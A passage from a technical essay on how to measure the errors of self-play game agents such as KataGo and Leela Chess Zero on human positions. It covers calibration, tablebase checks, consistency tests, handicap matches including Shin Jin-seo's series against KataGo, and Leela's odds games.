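None of these measures gives the agent's error, because networks differ in how well they extrapolate. In the descriptions of special networks on KataGo's site, the developers say they expect a network trained only on boards up to 15 by 15 to play reasonably on 19 by 19, perhaps very strongly by amateur standards. They also say that the official networks start to play nonsensically on boards more than 30 points wide, and that a network fine-tuned only on 9-by-9 positions will have lost its ability to judge other sizes.

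The most relevant case for human games is Lionffen b24c64, the small network mentioned earlier, which was posted on KataGo's site in September 2025. It was apparently tuned to beat superhuman opponents, and the developers caution that it "might be fragile" in unfamiliar situations and may be unsuitable for reviewing ordinary games. In normal games it may compete with KataGo's old 15-block networks, although it has only between as many parameters as the old 6-block and 10-block ones.

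The reweighting argument offers a plausible explanation. A small network has limited capacity, so tuning it for games against very strong opponents would favour the positions that occur in those games at the expense of others. The developers give no measurements, but an evaluator could test their warning by finding a 15-block network that scores 50% against Lionffen b24c64 in normal games, then comparing the two on human positions. If the warning is right, Lionffen should do worse on those positions, and the gap should grow as they get further from self-play.

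### What varied training games can cover

KataGo's developers have tried from the start to bring its training games closer to human games. Wu designed the 2019 training games to include handicap positions and positions resulting from human mistakes, which would not otherwise occur in self-play. On a full-size board, the network's raw policy chose an average of about 14 opening moves before search took over. The program also varied the board size, the rules and the komi, the points White receives for moving second. Komi was usually close to 7, but in 5% of games it came from a much wider range, so the network also learned from games in which one side started with an advantage.

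Another 5% were handicap games, in which Black received up to three free moves on a full-size board. In nine out of ten of these, the program raised the komi to make the game fair again, so White had an uncompensated disadvantage in only about one game in 200. Human handicaps commonly go up to nine stones.

Branched games addressed mistakes more directly. In 2.5% of positions, the program tried an alternative move and searched for the best reply. It drew 5% of these moves uniformly at random and the rest from the policy, sometimes with the probabilities flattened to make unlikely moves more common. This gave the network examples of how to punish moves that a full search would reject. Only a quarter of the branches continued for another move, a quarter of those for one more, and so on. The network therefore learned about isolated mistakes, whereas two amateurs may misjudge the same group for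 fifty moves. In a separate 5% of games, the program chose an unusual opening move, adjusted the komi and played the game to the end.

The added positions can change the weights a lot if they are ones that people reach but self-play rarely does. Raising the difficult family in the invented example from 0.1% to 2% of self-play would reduce its weight from 100 to 5. Adding random positions that people never reach would leave that weight almost unchanged. Wu's promotion test also left out much of this variety, since its 200 games had no handicaps or branches and always used a komi of 7.5.

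*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) proposes branching from positions where the agent is most uncertain, to speed up learning. This could also help with human positions, but only if self-play comes near them. A more direct approach is to change where training games begin. *Diversifying AI* (2023) did this in chess by starting half of the training games from puzzle positions.

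### What search can repair

Search can correct the network's error on a position if it looks far enough ahead to reach the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates accurately. This is how Grupen and colleagues' agents could play Tic-Tac-Toe perfectly despite faulty value estimates. In Go, Husna and Müller measured the benefit of search on 22 composed endgame puzzles in which White can win by half a point. Without search, the 18-block network chose a winning move 58.2% of the time, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 73.6%. A much weaker 6-block network improved only from 40.0% to 43.6%.

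As Husna and Müller increased the search budget towards 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one puzzle with a single winning move, the search's estimated win probability stayed below 40% for every move, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits went to a losing move. In another, the search gave high win probabilities to both winning and losing moves. It chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. These puzzles are deliberately difficult. On a larger, easier set, KataGo with 100 visits found a winning move in 98.3% of positions.

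Extra visits may not help, because the search averages the network's estimates. If the network overestimates White's chances by 0.3 in every position the search can reach, the average will be too high by 0.3 whether it covers 100 estimates or 100,000. Extra visits remove the error only when they reach positions that the network doesn't misjudge in the same way.

An evaluator should therefore record how the raw network, a short search and a long search each judge the same human positions. The short search matters because many web tools run KataGo with few visits. One user in the forum thread saw these tools' evaluations vary more than those from longer searches.

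## Score the agent on recorded human positions

The distance between human positions and self-play is only a sign that the agent may err in them. To measure how often it does, an evaluator has to run the agent on human positions and score its answers. Scoring is difficult when the agent is stronger than any human judge.

Suppose two club players reach a position with Black to move. Black plays A and later loses. The agent chooses B and gives Black a 90% chance of winning. An exact solver shows that A and B both force a win and that every other move loses. If the reference answer is the human move, the agent scores zero. If the reference is the game's result, the agent's squared error is 0.9² = 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% prediction. If the reference is the solver's verdict, the agent made no mistake. The evaluator should therefore choose the reference answer before running the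 test.

### Drawing the sample

Positions from the same game are not independent, because a game of 200 moves supplies 200 positions that all share one result. Silver and colleagues quote figures that show how misleading this can be, for an older 12-layer network trained on human games from the KGS server. Its error in predicting the winner was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new games from the same server. It would have done better on the new games by calling every position even, so it had probably memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

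An evaluator who trains or tunes anything on human games should therefore assign whole games, not single positions, to the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of training positions, and the measured error will be closer to 0.19 than to 0.37. An agent trained only by self-play has no human games to memorise, but KataGo has trained on some outside data since 2020, so the evaluator should ask its developers which positions they used.

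The overlap between positions also limits how much a large sample is worth. If m positions come from each game and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then N positions carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Take 1,000 games with 200 positions each and a correlation of 0.5. The 200,000 positions are worth about 1,990 independent ones. Five positions from each game would be worth about 1,670, for a fortieth of the computation. Error bars should come from resampling whole games, because a formula that treats the 200,000 positions as independent would make them ten times too narrow.

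The players' level and the date of the games matter too. Facebook AI Research (2019) compared ELF OpenGo's preferred moves with those played in 87,000 professional games from 1700 to 2018. Agreement tended to rise over the period, with a sudden increase in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Facebook AI Research suggests that strong programs improved professional play, but cautions that the correlation is not conclusive. Professionals may also have started copying the programs' moves, which would raise agreement even if the moves were no better. Either way, scoring the agent on recent professional games partly tests it on its own style. Games from before 2016 avoid this problem, and amateur games probably reduce it.

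### Agreement with the human move

The easiest score to compute is the share of positions in which the agent's first choice is the move the person played. AlphaGo Zero's human-trained counterpart had the best score on professional games, 54.3%, although it was a far weaker player than AlphaGo Zero. That test used each network's top-ranked move without any search.

The human-trained network learned from amateur games but was tested on professional ones. It matched 60.4% of moves in new amateur games and six points fewer in the professional games, a drop larger than its lead over either self-play network. A network trained on professional games might have matched more of the moves, so the comparison probably understates how much human data helps with predicting humans. Silver and colleagues give no error bars, but a gap of three to five points would be hard to attribute to chance with even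 a few hundred games.

Silver and colleagues separated agreement from strength more cleanly in another experiment, because every network in it learned from the same two million self-play games. They compared designs that used separate networks for the policy and the value estimate with designs that used one network for both. Using one network slightly lowered agreement with professional moves, but it also reduced the error in predicting winners and added about 600 Elo points to AlphaGo's playing strength. An evaluator who chose between the designs by move agreement would have picked the weaker one.

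ELF OpenGo provides similar evidence, because its agreement with professionals levelled off while the network was still getting stronger. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tested successive versions of the network on 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. Agreement reached about 46% after 125,000 of the 1.5 million training steps and then stayed there. The network matched the strength of an earlier prototype only after about a million steps, and by the end of training it was beating the prototype 60% of the time. The prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

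Agreement also varies by stage of the game. Tian and colleagues measured it separately for moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180, and the three rates settled at different levels. They attribute this to early moves being more ambiguous, since several openings may be equally good and a person can play only one. If one collection contains more opening positions than another, an agent's overall agreement will differ between them even if its judgement is equally good in both. Reporting agreement in a table with one row per stage avoids this problem.

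Facebook AI Research used its 87,000 games to grade the human players, rather than the agent, by their agreement with ELF OpenGo. Such grades are useful to a student, but they aren't evidence that the agent is right. ELF OpenGo rejected the most famous move of Honinbo Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether Shusaku or the agent was wrong.

### Predicting the winner

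The value estimate is easier to score than the move because every finished game has a result. The estimate v corresponds to a win probability p = (v + 1)/2, and y is 1 if the player to move went on to win and 0 otherwise. Silver and colleagues report the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, which is the average of (p − y)² over the sample. On professional games, the human-trained network's error was 17% lower than the error from always guessing 50%, while the smaller and larger self-play networks' errors were 29% and 28% lower.

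The 29% reduction is larger than it sounds, because even a perfect forecaster could not have removed all of the error. If the true chance of winning is q, the best possible forecast still has an expected error of q(1 − q). For example, if the player who is ahead has a true winning chance of 50% in a third of the positions, 75% in another third and 95% in the rest, a forecaster who knew these chances exactly would still score 0.162. The lowest achievable error depends on the games, so Brier scores from different collections are hard to compare.

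The larger self-play network was a much better player after its 40 days of training, yet its error was no lower. The difference was only 0.003, which could be due to chance. If the error per game has a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 1,000 games has a standard error of about 0.005. A game-by-game comparison of the two networks would be more precise, but Silver and colleagues report only the averages. The larger network may also have been better at identifying who was ahead but worse at estimating how often people hold on to a lead.

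A Brier score mixes these two abilities. Suppose an agent gives the player to move either a 90% or a 10% chance, equally often. In self-play the forecasts are accurate, and its error is 0.09. Club players, however, win from the favourable positions only 70% of the time. The error on their games is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

which is the score for calling every position even. Yet the agent has correctly identified which player is more likely to win every time. Its only fault is overconfidence about human play.

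To separate the two, the evaluator sorts the positions into groups by forecast. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the positions, with forecast pₖ and an actual win rate of oₖ, and let o be the win rate over the whole sample. Then

Brier score = Σ wₖ (pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ (oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first sum measures miscalibration, the gap between forecasts and results. The second measures how well the forecasts separate winning positions from losing ones, so larger is better. The final term depends only on the games. In the example the three terms are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.25, so the agent's overconfidence worsens its score by as much as the information in its forecasts improves it.

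The remedy is to rescale the forecasts. The evaluator converts each probability into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), multiplies it by a constant and converts it back. With a constant of 0.39, a forecast of 90% becomes 70% and the error falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The evaluator should fit the constant on one set of games and measure the error on another, preferably with a separate constant for each level of player, since beginners lose from winning positions more often than professionals do. If rescaling does not help, the agent may be unable to tell who is ahead in these positions, which is a more serious fault.

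Silver and colleagues' averages do not distinguish these cases. The human-trained network's score of 0.207 could reflect poor judgement of positions, poor calibration or both. The same network scored 0.185 on new amateur games, close to the self-play networks' scores on professional games, but the amateur and professional games may not be equally predictable.

### Positions with known answers

Game results and human moves are noisy references because people make mistakes. Endgame tablebases provide a perfect reference for a small part of chess. A tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces, its result under perfect play, and the moves that preserve that result. Researchers have completed tablebases for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

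Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on every three- and four-piece position in nine types of endgame, leaving out positions where all moves lead to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slower win was still correct. They used two networks from the same training run, one near the beginning, after 60 updates, and the run's best up to May 2021. Adding up their counts over about 20.7 million positions gives these mistake rates:

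| | Network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.003% |

The strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the early network with search. With the strong network and search, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames and 714 in the four-piece ones, or about one in 29,000 positions. More than half of those mistakes came in endgames with a king and pawn against a king and pawn.

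The remaining errors were not spread evenly. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions are draws. The strong network alone chose a losing move in 2% of those draws but spoiled only about 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by how many moves away the decisive result was, and the network's error rate was higher in groups with fewer positions. This fits the argument that self-play neglects rare positions. It is indirect evidence, though, because a type of position can be rare in a tablebase and common in training games, and Haque and colleagues left counting the training positions to future work. (Their breakdown of errors into wins and draws also contains figures that do not match the totals. For a pawn against a rook, it has search doubling the error rate in winning positions, while the total number of mistakes falls from 13,227 to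 196. A misprint is the likely cause.)

A rate of one mistake in 29,000 should not be applied directly to human games. Haque and colleagues gave every legal position equal weight, including many that no sensible game would reach, and four-piece endings are among the simplest in chess. Husna and Müller report that the work on Leela also found five-piece endings that were far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search. An evaluator can get a more relevant figure by taking every position with seven or fewer pieces from a collection of human games and checking the agent's move against the tablebase. The tablebase's answers are certain, though this method covers only the end of those games.

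Husna and Müller describe a study by Romein and Bal, who had completely solved the traditional board game awari. When checked against this solution, the two leading programs' moves were correct only 82% and 87% of the time, though experts had assumed that both programs were almost perfect.

The score also depends on what the evaluator counts as correct. In their solved Go endgames, Husna and Müller checked whether a move preserved the win and, as a stricter standard, whether it had the best "incentive", a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves the position. On one set of 345 endgames, KataGo's 18-block network with 100 visits always preserved the win, but it found a best-incentive move only 73.8% of the time. The first figure is relevant to whether KataGo will win, and the second to whether someone can use it to learn which endgame move is biggest.

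Easy positions can inflate either figure. Positions in the sets where KataGo did best often had four to ten winning moves, while the hardest puzzles had only one or two. If eight of 20 reasonable-looking moves win, a player who picks randomly among the 20 scores 40% on average. Reporting the number of winning moves with each result shows readers how hard the test was.

Small error rates per move add up over a game. A player who finds a winning move 98.3% of the time, as KataGo did on the easier set of endgames, would get through six such decisions in a row about 90% of the time. That is close to KataGo's 90.8% success rate in full games from the same set, though the match is partly luck because the search budgets differ. An evaluator who reports only the error per position will make the agent look safer than it is over a whole game.

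### Ladders

A person can work out the answer to some middle-game positions even though no solver covers the whole board. Ladders are the best-known case in Go. Each move in the chase is nearly forced, so a beginner can follow it across the board to see whether the fleeing stones escape. The outcome often depends on a single stone far from where the ladder starts.

Tian and colleagues assembled 100 ladder scenarios and tested ELF OpenGo on them throughout its training. The mistake rate fluctuated widely. It tended to fall while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) stayed constant, rise when the researchers reduced the learning rate, and then fall again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped, but mistakes remained late in training. Every version was tested on the same scenarios, so differences between ladders cannot explain the fluctuations.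 But the sample is small for estimating how often the agent would fail in other ladders. A measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks have to memorise particular ladders because their design makes the general pattern hard to learn. Facebook AI Research adds a reason search may not solve this problem. Monte Carlo tree search samples continuations, and even if it has a 98% chance of picking the right move at each step, it follows a 30-move ladder correctly to the end only 55% of the time. The test would be worth repeating on KataGo's new transformer networks, whose layers connect distant points directly.

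This weakness did not stop the prototype from beating professionals. In those games it ran about 80,000 simulations per move, far more than in the ladder test. Its estimated chance of winning still dropped suddenly at times, which Tian and colleagues attribute to flaws such as its handling of ladders. The professionals gained an advantage each time but could not keep it. An agent can therefore win every game and still make errors that a test on selected positions would reveal. Those errors may matter more to someone who uses the agent to review games than to someone who plays against it.

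### A longer search as the reference

Most human positions have no solver and no simple sequence to read out. The usual substitute is a much longer search, which gives an estimated value V for each move. The loss from the agent's move a is then

loss = V(best move) − V(a)

Loss is more informative than agreement because it distinguishes a harmless difference in style from a blunder. In Go, the evaluator can measure loss in points as well as win probability.

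This calculation can overstate how much the agent's moves lose. Suppose ten moves are equally good, but the long search estimates each one with a random error of two points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about three points too high on average, so any move the agent chooses will seem to lose about three points. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one search to select the best move and another to compare it with the agent's. The second search should visit both moves equally often, because otherwise it may visit the one it rates higher 50,000 times and the other only a dozen times.

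The second search should also use a different network if a strong enough one is available, because more visits do not always make the reference more accurate. On the hard endgame puzzles, KataGo eventually did worse with larger searches. In chess, Haque and colleagues studied a position in which Leela's network and its search both chose a king move that only draws, and the search did not switch to a winning move until about 12,000 simulations. An evaluator who used 1,600 simulations as the reference would have recorded the agent's mistake as correct.

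When some answers are known, Husna and Müller also suggest checking whether the estimated win probability is near 1 for every winning move and near 0 for every losing move. If winning and losing moves have similar estimates, as in the puzzle where KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one, a correct choice is mostly luck.

### Consistency checks

An evaluator can also detect errors without knowing any right answers, by asking the agent about two positions that must have the same value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero with 400 simulations per position. If two equivalent positions get values v₁ and v₂, at least one of the values must be wrong by

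|v₁ − v₂| / 2

or more, whatever the true value is.

Fluri and colleagues used four checks. The first compares a position with its mirror image, in which White and Black exchange places. The second compares the evaluation before and after a move that is the only legal one, since the player has no choice. The third plays the agent's own recommended move, which should not change the value if that move is the best one. These three checks used 400,000 positions from a database of human chess games. The fourth rotates or reflects the board. This is valid only in positions without pawns or castling, which are rare in master games, so they generated 200,000 artificial positions for it.

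Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The table gives the share of positions in which the two evaluations differed by more than the stated amount.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange White and Black | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
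| Rotate or reflect (artificial positions) | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Most of the differences are small, and some drift is normal after a recommended move because the game is one step closer to its end. But in about 120 human positions, or 0.03%, Leela's evaluation changed by more than half a point after its own recommended move. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

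The rows of the table are not directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues compared seven transformed boards and recorded the largest difference, so the agent had more chances to fail. Exchanging the colours may be an easy check. AlphaGo Zero's input always shows the board from the point of view of the player to move. If Leela's does the same, the network receives almost identical inputs for the original and colour-swapped positions, and passing the check is only weak evidence of consistency.

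The same caution applies to rotating a Go board. AlphaGo Zero's search randomly rotates or reflects the board before each evaluation, so differences between orientations tend to average out. The evaluator should check the network without search, where these differences are visible. Swapping the colours also requires reversing the komi.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Eight times as many simulations reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At that rate, halving the failures takes two to four times as much computation. Fluri and colleagues also used an optimisation procedure to find board transformations that caused large differences, which produced up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Those positions are useful for debugging, but they are not a random sample, so their failure rate does not estimate how often the agent would fail on human games.

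Consistency is a weaker standard than correctness, since an agent that called every position a draw would pass all four checks. Each large failure proves an error, but the failure rate is only a lower limit on the error rate. It is best to report the failure rates for human positions and for the agent's own games side by side. If the agent fails 0.03% of the time in its own games and 0.3% in amateur games, its evaluations are less reliable on human input. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct value of any position.

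A board has few exact symmetries, so an evaluator may want to try smaller changes, such as adding a stone that should make no difference. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* took this approach in Go. Fluri and colleagues describe such tests as needing an examiner, either a person or a stronger program, to judge that the two boards are equivalent. These tests can be run on almost any human position, but the examiner can be wrong. A stone added inside an opponent's secure territory looks harmless, but if it lies in the path of a ladder that starts on the other side of the board, a large change in the agent's evaluation would be correct. Before counting such a change as an error, the evaluator should play out both positions or search them deeply with another program.

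## Play matches from human openings and handicap positions

To find out whether an agent's errors on recorded positions make it lose games, an evaluator can start games from human positions and let the agent play them to the end.

### Paired games from the same position

The agent and its opponent play each position twice, swapping sides after the first game. Without the swap, the score would depend on the position as much as on the players. Suppose the two are equally strong, and Black wins 80% of their games from some position. If the agent always plays Black, it scores 80% and appears to be 241 Elo points stronger. Swapping sides brings its average to 50%, the correct score for equally strong players.

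Lopsided positions still distort the result, even with the swap. Say the agent is 200 points stronger than its opponent, and the position is worth 400 points to Black. The agent wins 97% of its games as Black and 24% as White. The average is 60%, which the ordinary Elo formula converts into a lead of only 74 points. The remedy is to add a term b for Black's advantage:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B ± b)/400))

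The sign is plus when A has Black and minus when A has White. The two results now imply leads of 600 and −200 points, which average to the correct 200. Two games are far too few to estimate b for a single position, so the evaluator should group positions by how far ahead Black is and fit one value of b per group. In Go, the evaluator can also adjust the komi to make each position roughly even. A program other than the agent should judge what is even, because it is most important to test the agent on positions it misjudges.

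The evaluator then fits one rating to games from the normal start and another to games from human positions, with the same opponents and search budgets in both. With 400 games of each kind against an equal opponent, the difference between the two ratings has a standard error of about 25 points, so a drop of less than 50 points could be due to chance. Playing 200 positions once with each colour is better than playing 20 positions ten times with each, because two programs may repeat much the same game from the same position.

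At least one opponent should come from a different family of programs than the agent. A related program may misplay the same positions, so the agent's rating might not fall even if it plays them badly.

### AlphaZero and the common chess openings

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports an early version of this test. AlphaZero played Stockfish from the 12 most common openings in an online database of human chess games, each played there more than 100,000 times. It played a 100-game match from each opening, taking both colours, and won all 12 matches convincingly.

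In a separate match from the normal start, with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its 64% score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, with a 95% range of roughly 68 to 134. Matches of this size can rule out a collapse in a particular opening, but the results of two such matches would have to differ by nearly 50 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

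The more serious limitation is that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 openings by itself and played them often during training. The matches therefore show only that it could handle a range of familiar openings. A position from move 30 of an amateur game would be a harder test, because two copies of AlphaZero might never reach anything like it.

### When one side starts far ahead

Handicap positions are further from ordinary self-play, and paired games from them reveal little about the difference between two programs of similar strength. If the handicap is worth 800 points, an agent that is 100 points stronger than its opponent wins 99.4% of games with the advantage and 1.7% without it. Its average score is 50.6%, which corresponds to a lead of only four points. It is more informative to give a weaker opponent the advantage in every game and find the handicap at which both sides score 50%.

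One way to find that handicap is to change it after each game. The organisers of a Go event in April 2026 planned to do this in games between professionals and an AI program, and xela (2026) tallied the results in the forum thread *Code Name*. The human side lost the only three-stone game on time, won the only four-stone game, won one of three at five stones and won both at six. Each player had just five minutes plus three 30-second periods. Seven games are too few to locate the break-even handicap, and the human side's results did not improve steadily as the handicap grew.

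### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. Shin, as Black, had two stones on the board before White's first move, and White received only half a point of komi. In an interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse put Shin's advantage at about 18 to 18.5 points.

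Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, a Korean newspaper report, gives the match conditions. Shin had five hours per game and then a single 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The Go server Tygem ran KataGo on a dedicated machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Neither report names the network, but it was presumably convolutional, since the series took place before the first transformers entered KataGo's training run.

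Shin planned to avoid fighting in the first game and protect his lead. KataGo's second move was a very unusual approach to one of his corner stones. The Korean reporter Son recounts that Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but that it made a month of preparation useless. Shin stayed ahead until a middle-game fight, when he tried to split two White groups and the broadcast estimate favoured White for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind.

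In the second game, Shin chose an opening sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed it without error, then cut White's large central group in two and won by 4.5 points. Morse points out that working out such a sequence during a game would be extremely hard, but Shin had memorised the answers from studying with KataGo. A program that models its opponent as a weaker copy of itself cannot allow for this kind of preparation. Shin won the much quieter third game by 11.5 points.

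Few people had expected this. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered one win a success, and that some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six stones. Shin had told reporters that three stones would give him the advantage, but International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two. Morse estimates that FineArt, another Go program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals.

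Those casual games allow one minute per move, so the slower clock may explain some of the difference. Shin had also spent months studying KataGo, which anyone can download. After the series, he said of two-stone games, "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo."

### What a 99% estimate forecasts

The broadcast gave Shin a 99% chance of winning and an 18.5-point lead at the start, yet he lost one game in three. Neither International Business Times Australia, which attributes the estimate to "broadcast win-probability models", nor the Korea Times names the program. Morse says Go broadcasts generally show KataGo's win rate, so KataGo is the likely source, though unconfirmed for this match. The reports disagree about the third game. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95% according to the Korea Times, and never below 99% according to Kyunghyang Shinmun.

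If the estimate came from KataGo or a similar program, it was a forecast for two copies of that program playing on from the handicap position. A simple model shows how much the forecast can change when a person takes one side. Black's final margin is the initial 18.5 points minus the points that Black loses to White, on balance, during the game. Between two copies, this net loss averages zero. If it varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, Black wins 99% of the time. For a person whose net loss averages μ, with the same variation,

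P(Black wins) = Φ((18.5 − μ) / 8)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who loses 14 points per game on average wins 71% of the time. At 18.5 points the chance is 50%, and at 25 it is 21%. So the starting position can be a 99% win for a copy of KataGo and an even game for a strong professional. (I.e. both forecasts can be correct. The 8 points are an assumption chosen to match the 99%, and a person's games probably vary more.)

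Shin's net losses in the three games were about 47, 14 and 7 points. The average is 23, more than his starting advantage, even though he won the series. The first figure probably exaggerates his weakness, since a player who is behind takes risks that often make the final margin worse. Morse doubts that the 7-point loss in the third game, which is close to a normal komi, means Shin could keep a game close with only the small handicap of moving first and giving White no komi. Shin was deliberately giving up points to keep the position simple, which he could do only because he had started so far ahead.

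The rescaling that corrects overconfident forecasts for games between equal players is not enough here. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant moves every forecast towards 50% but never past it, so a player with a 99% estimate always remains the favourite. For unequal players, the correction also needs a term g for the gap in skill:

log-odds of a human win = c · (log-odds of the agent's estimate) − g

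With c = 0.39, a 99% estimate becomes 86%. With g = 1.8 as well, it becomes 50%. An evaluator would have to fit both numbers to many handicap games, and g would change with the player and the clock.

### How little three games settle

Shin won two of three games (67%), but the exact 95% confidence interval for Shin's chance of winning runs from about 9% to 99%. With two stones, Shin could be anywhere from 390 Elo points weaker than KataGo to 830 points stronger.

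The two earlier expectations both fall just inside this interval. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, in line with Morse's figure for FineArt, he would have won at least two of the three games 2.8% of the time. If it had been 99%, he would have lost at least one game 3.0% of the time. Both outcomes are unlikely, and a chance between 10% and 99% fits much better, but three games are too few to estimate it precisely. The calculation also assumes that the games were independent and that Shin's chance of winning stayed constant, although he changed his approach after the first loss.

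Narrowing the interval to 100 points either way would take about 47 games, if the players were evenly matched. Morse heard that the sponsors hope to hold a match every year. At three games a year, 47 games would take nearly 16 years, and both the player and the program would have changed long before then.

### Playing well from a lost position

An agent that gives a handicap has to play from behind, a skill that games without a handicap train poorly. If its estimated chance of winning is between 0.9% and 1.1% whichever move it makes, the search has little basis for choosing between them, so its choices depend mostly on the policy and small errors in the value estimates. In an endnote to its 2019 post on KataGo, Jane Street says that AlphaZero-style programs behave extremely poorly in this situation unless they have a second goal, such as the score.

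KataGo also tries to maximize its score. If two moves both leave White with a 1% chance of winning, but one leaves White 18 points behind and the other 15, KataGo chooses the second. This keeps its play sensible when it is losing, but the move that saves the most points may not be the one most likely to beat a person. A move that loses a point could create a problem that the person gets wrong half the time.

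KataGo also has a handicap mode for this purpose. As Morse describes it in Lantz's interview, the developers trained KataGo on games in which one side could search more than the other. In handicap mode, it plays as if its opponent were a copy with a smaller search budget, and so tries aggressive moves that such an opponent couldn't refute. Morse says this mode was off during the Shin series, but there is some reason for doubt. The strange approach move in the first game looked to him like handicap mode, and he considers that move extremely unlikely under the normal settings. On the other hand, Shin said KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which fits better with the mode being off. If Morse is right, Shin beat a version of KataGo set up for even games, and the handicap mode might have done better.

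Chess provides stronger evidence that training for handicaps matters. Since 2024, a group of volunteers has adapted Leela Chess Zero to play "odds" games, in which it starts without one or more of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches at knight odds against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024, David Navara won six games, lost two and drew two against a strong ordinary network. That December, Awonder Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven against a specialised network. The program's score rose from 30% to 68%, a gain of about 280 Elo points. The matches had only 10 and 14 games, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, but other leading grandmasters who then played the specialised network had similar results to Liang's.

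The developers had the original program play knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play, then fine-tuned the network on those games (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). This changed both the starting positions and the opponent, so the match results don't show which change mattered more. In an unofficial match at 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, an early version beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, two losses and two draws.

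More search can make an odds program worse against people. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, says that a deep search rates every move as hopeless and then picks the one that would last longest against a program like Stockfish. A shallower search is more likely to choose a move that only a very strong opponent would refute. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds programs, therefore limited Leela to 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and 800 at queen odds. He agreed with another forum user that the problem is the search method, which should weigh the opponent's replies by how likely they are.

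The developers chose these limits by testing against engines trained to play like human grandmasters. In those tests, 15,000 positions per move worked best at knight odds, but Leela's results against people improved after Kaufman raised the limit from 20,000 to 30,000. He couldn't explain the difference and said luck might have affected the Benjamin match. These engines are useful for choosing settings, but an evaluator still needs games against people to confirm the choice.

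The table shows some of Leela's results against human players. A clock of 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. The clock applies to the human, since Leela usually moves within a second or two. All the results after the first come from networks trained for odds games.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Human's clock | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, 2024 | Knight | Fast, partly 3+2 | 3 of 10 |
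| Awonder Liang, 2024 | Knight | Fast, partly 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 |
| Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5 of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 44.5 of 59 |
| Jerusalem players, 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22 of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen, for opponent's knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 |

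Nakamura's results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), which also reports that he drew an even faster match at queen odds. His rook-odds games are probably also included in the top-50 total.

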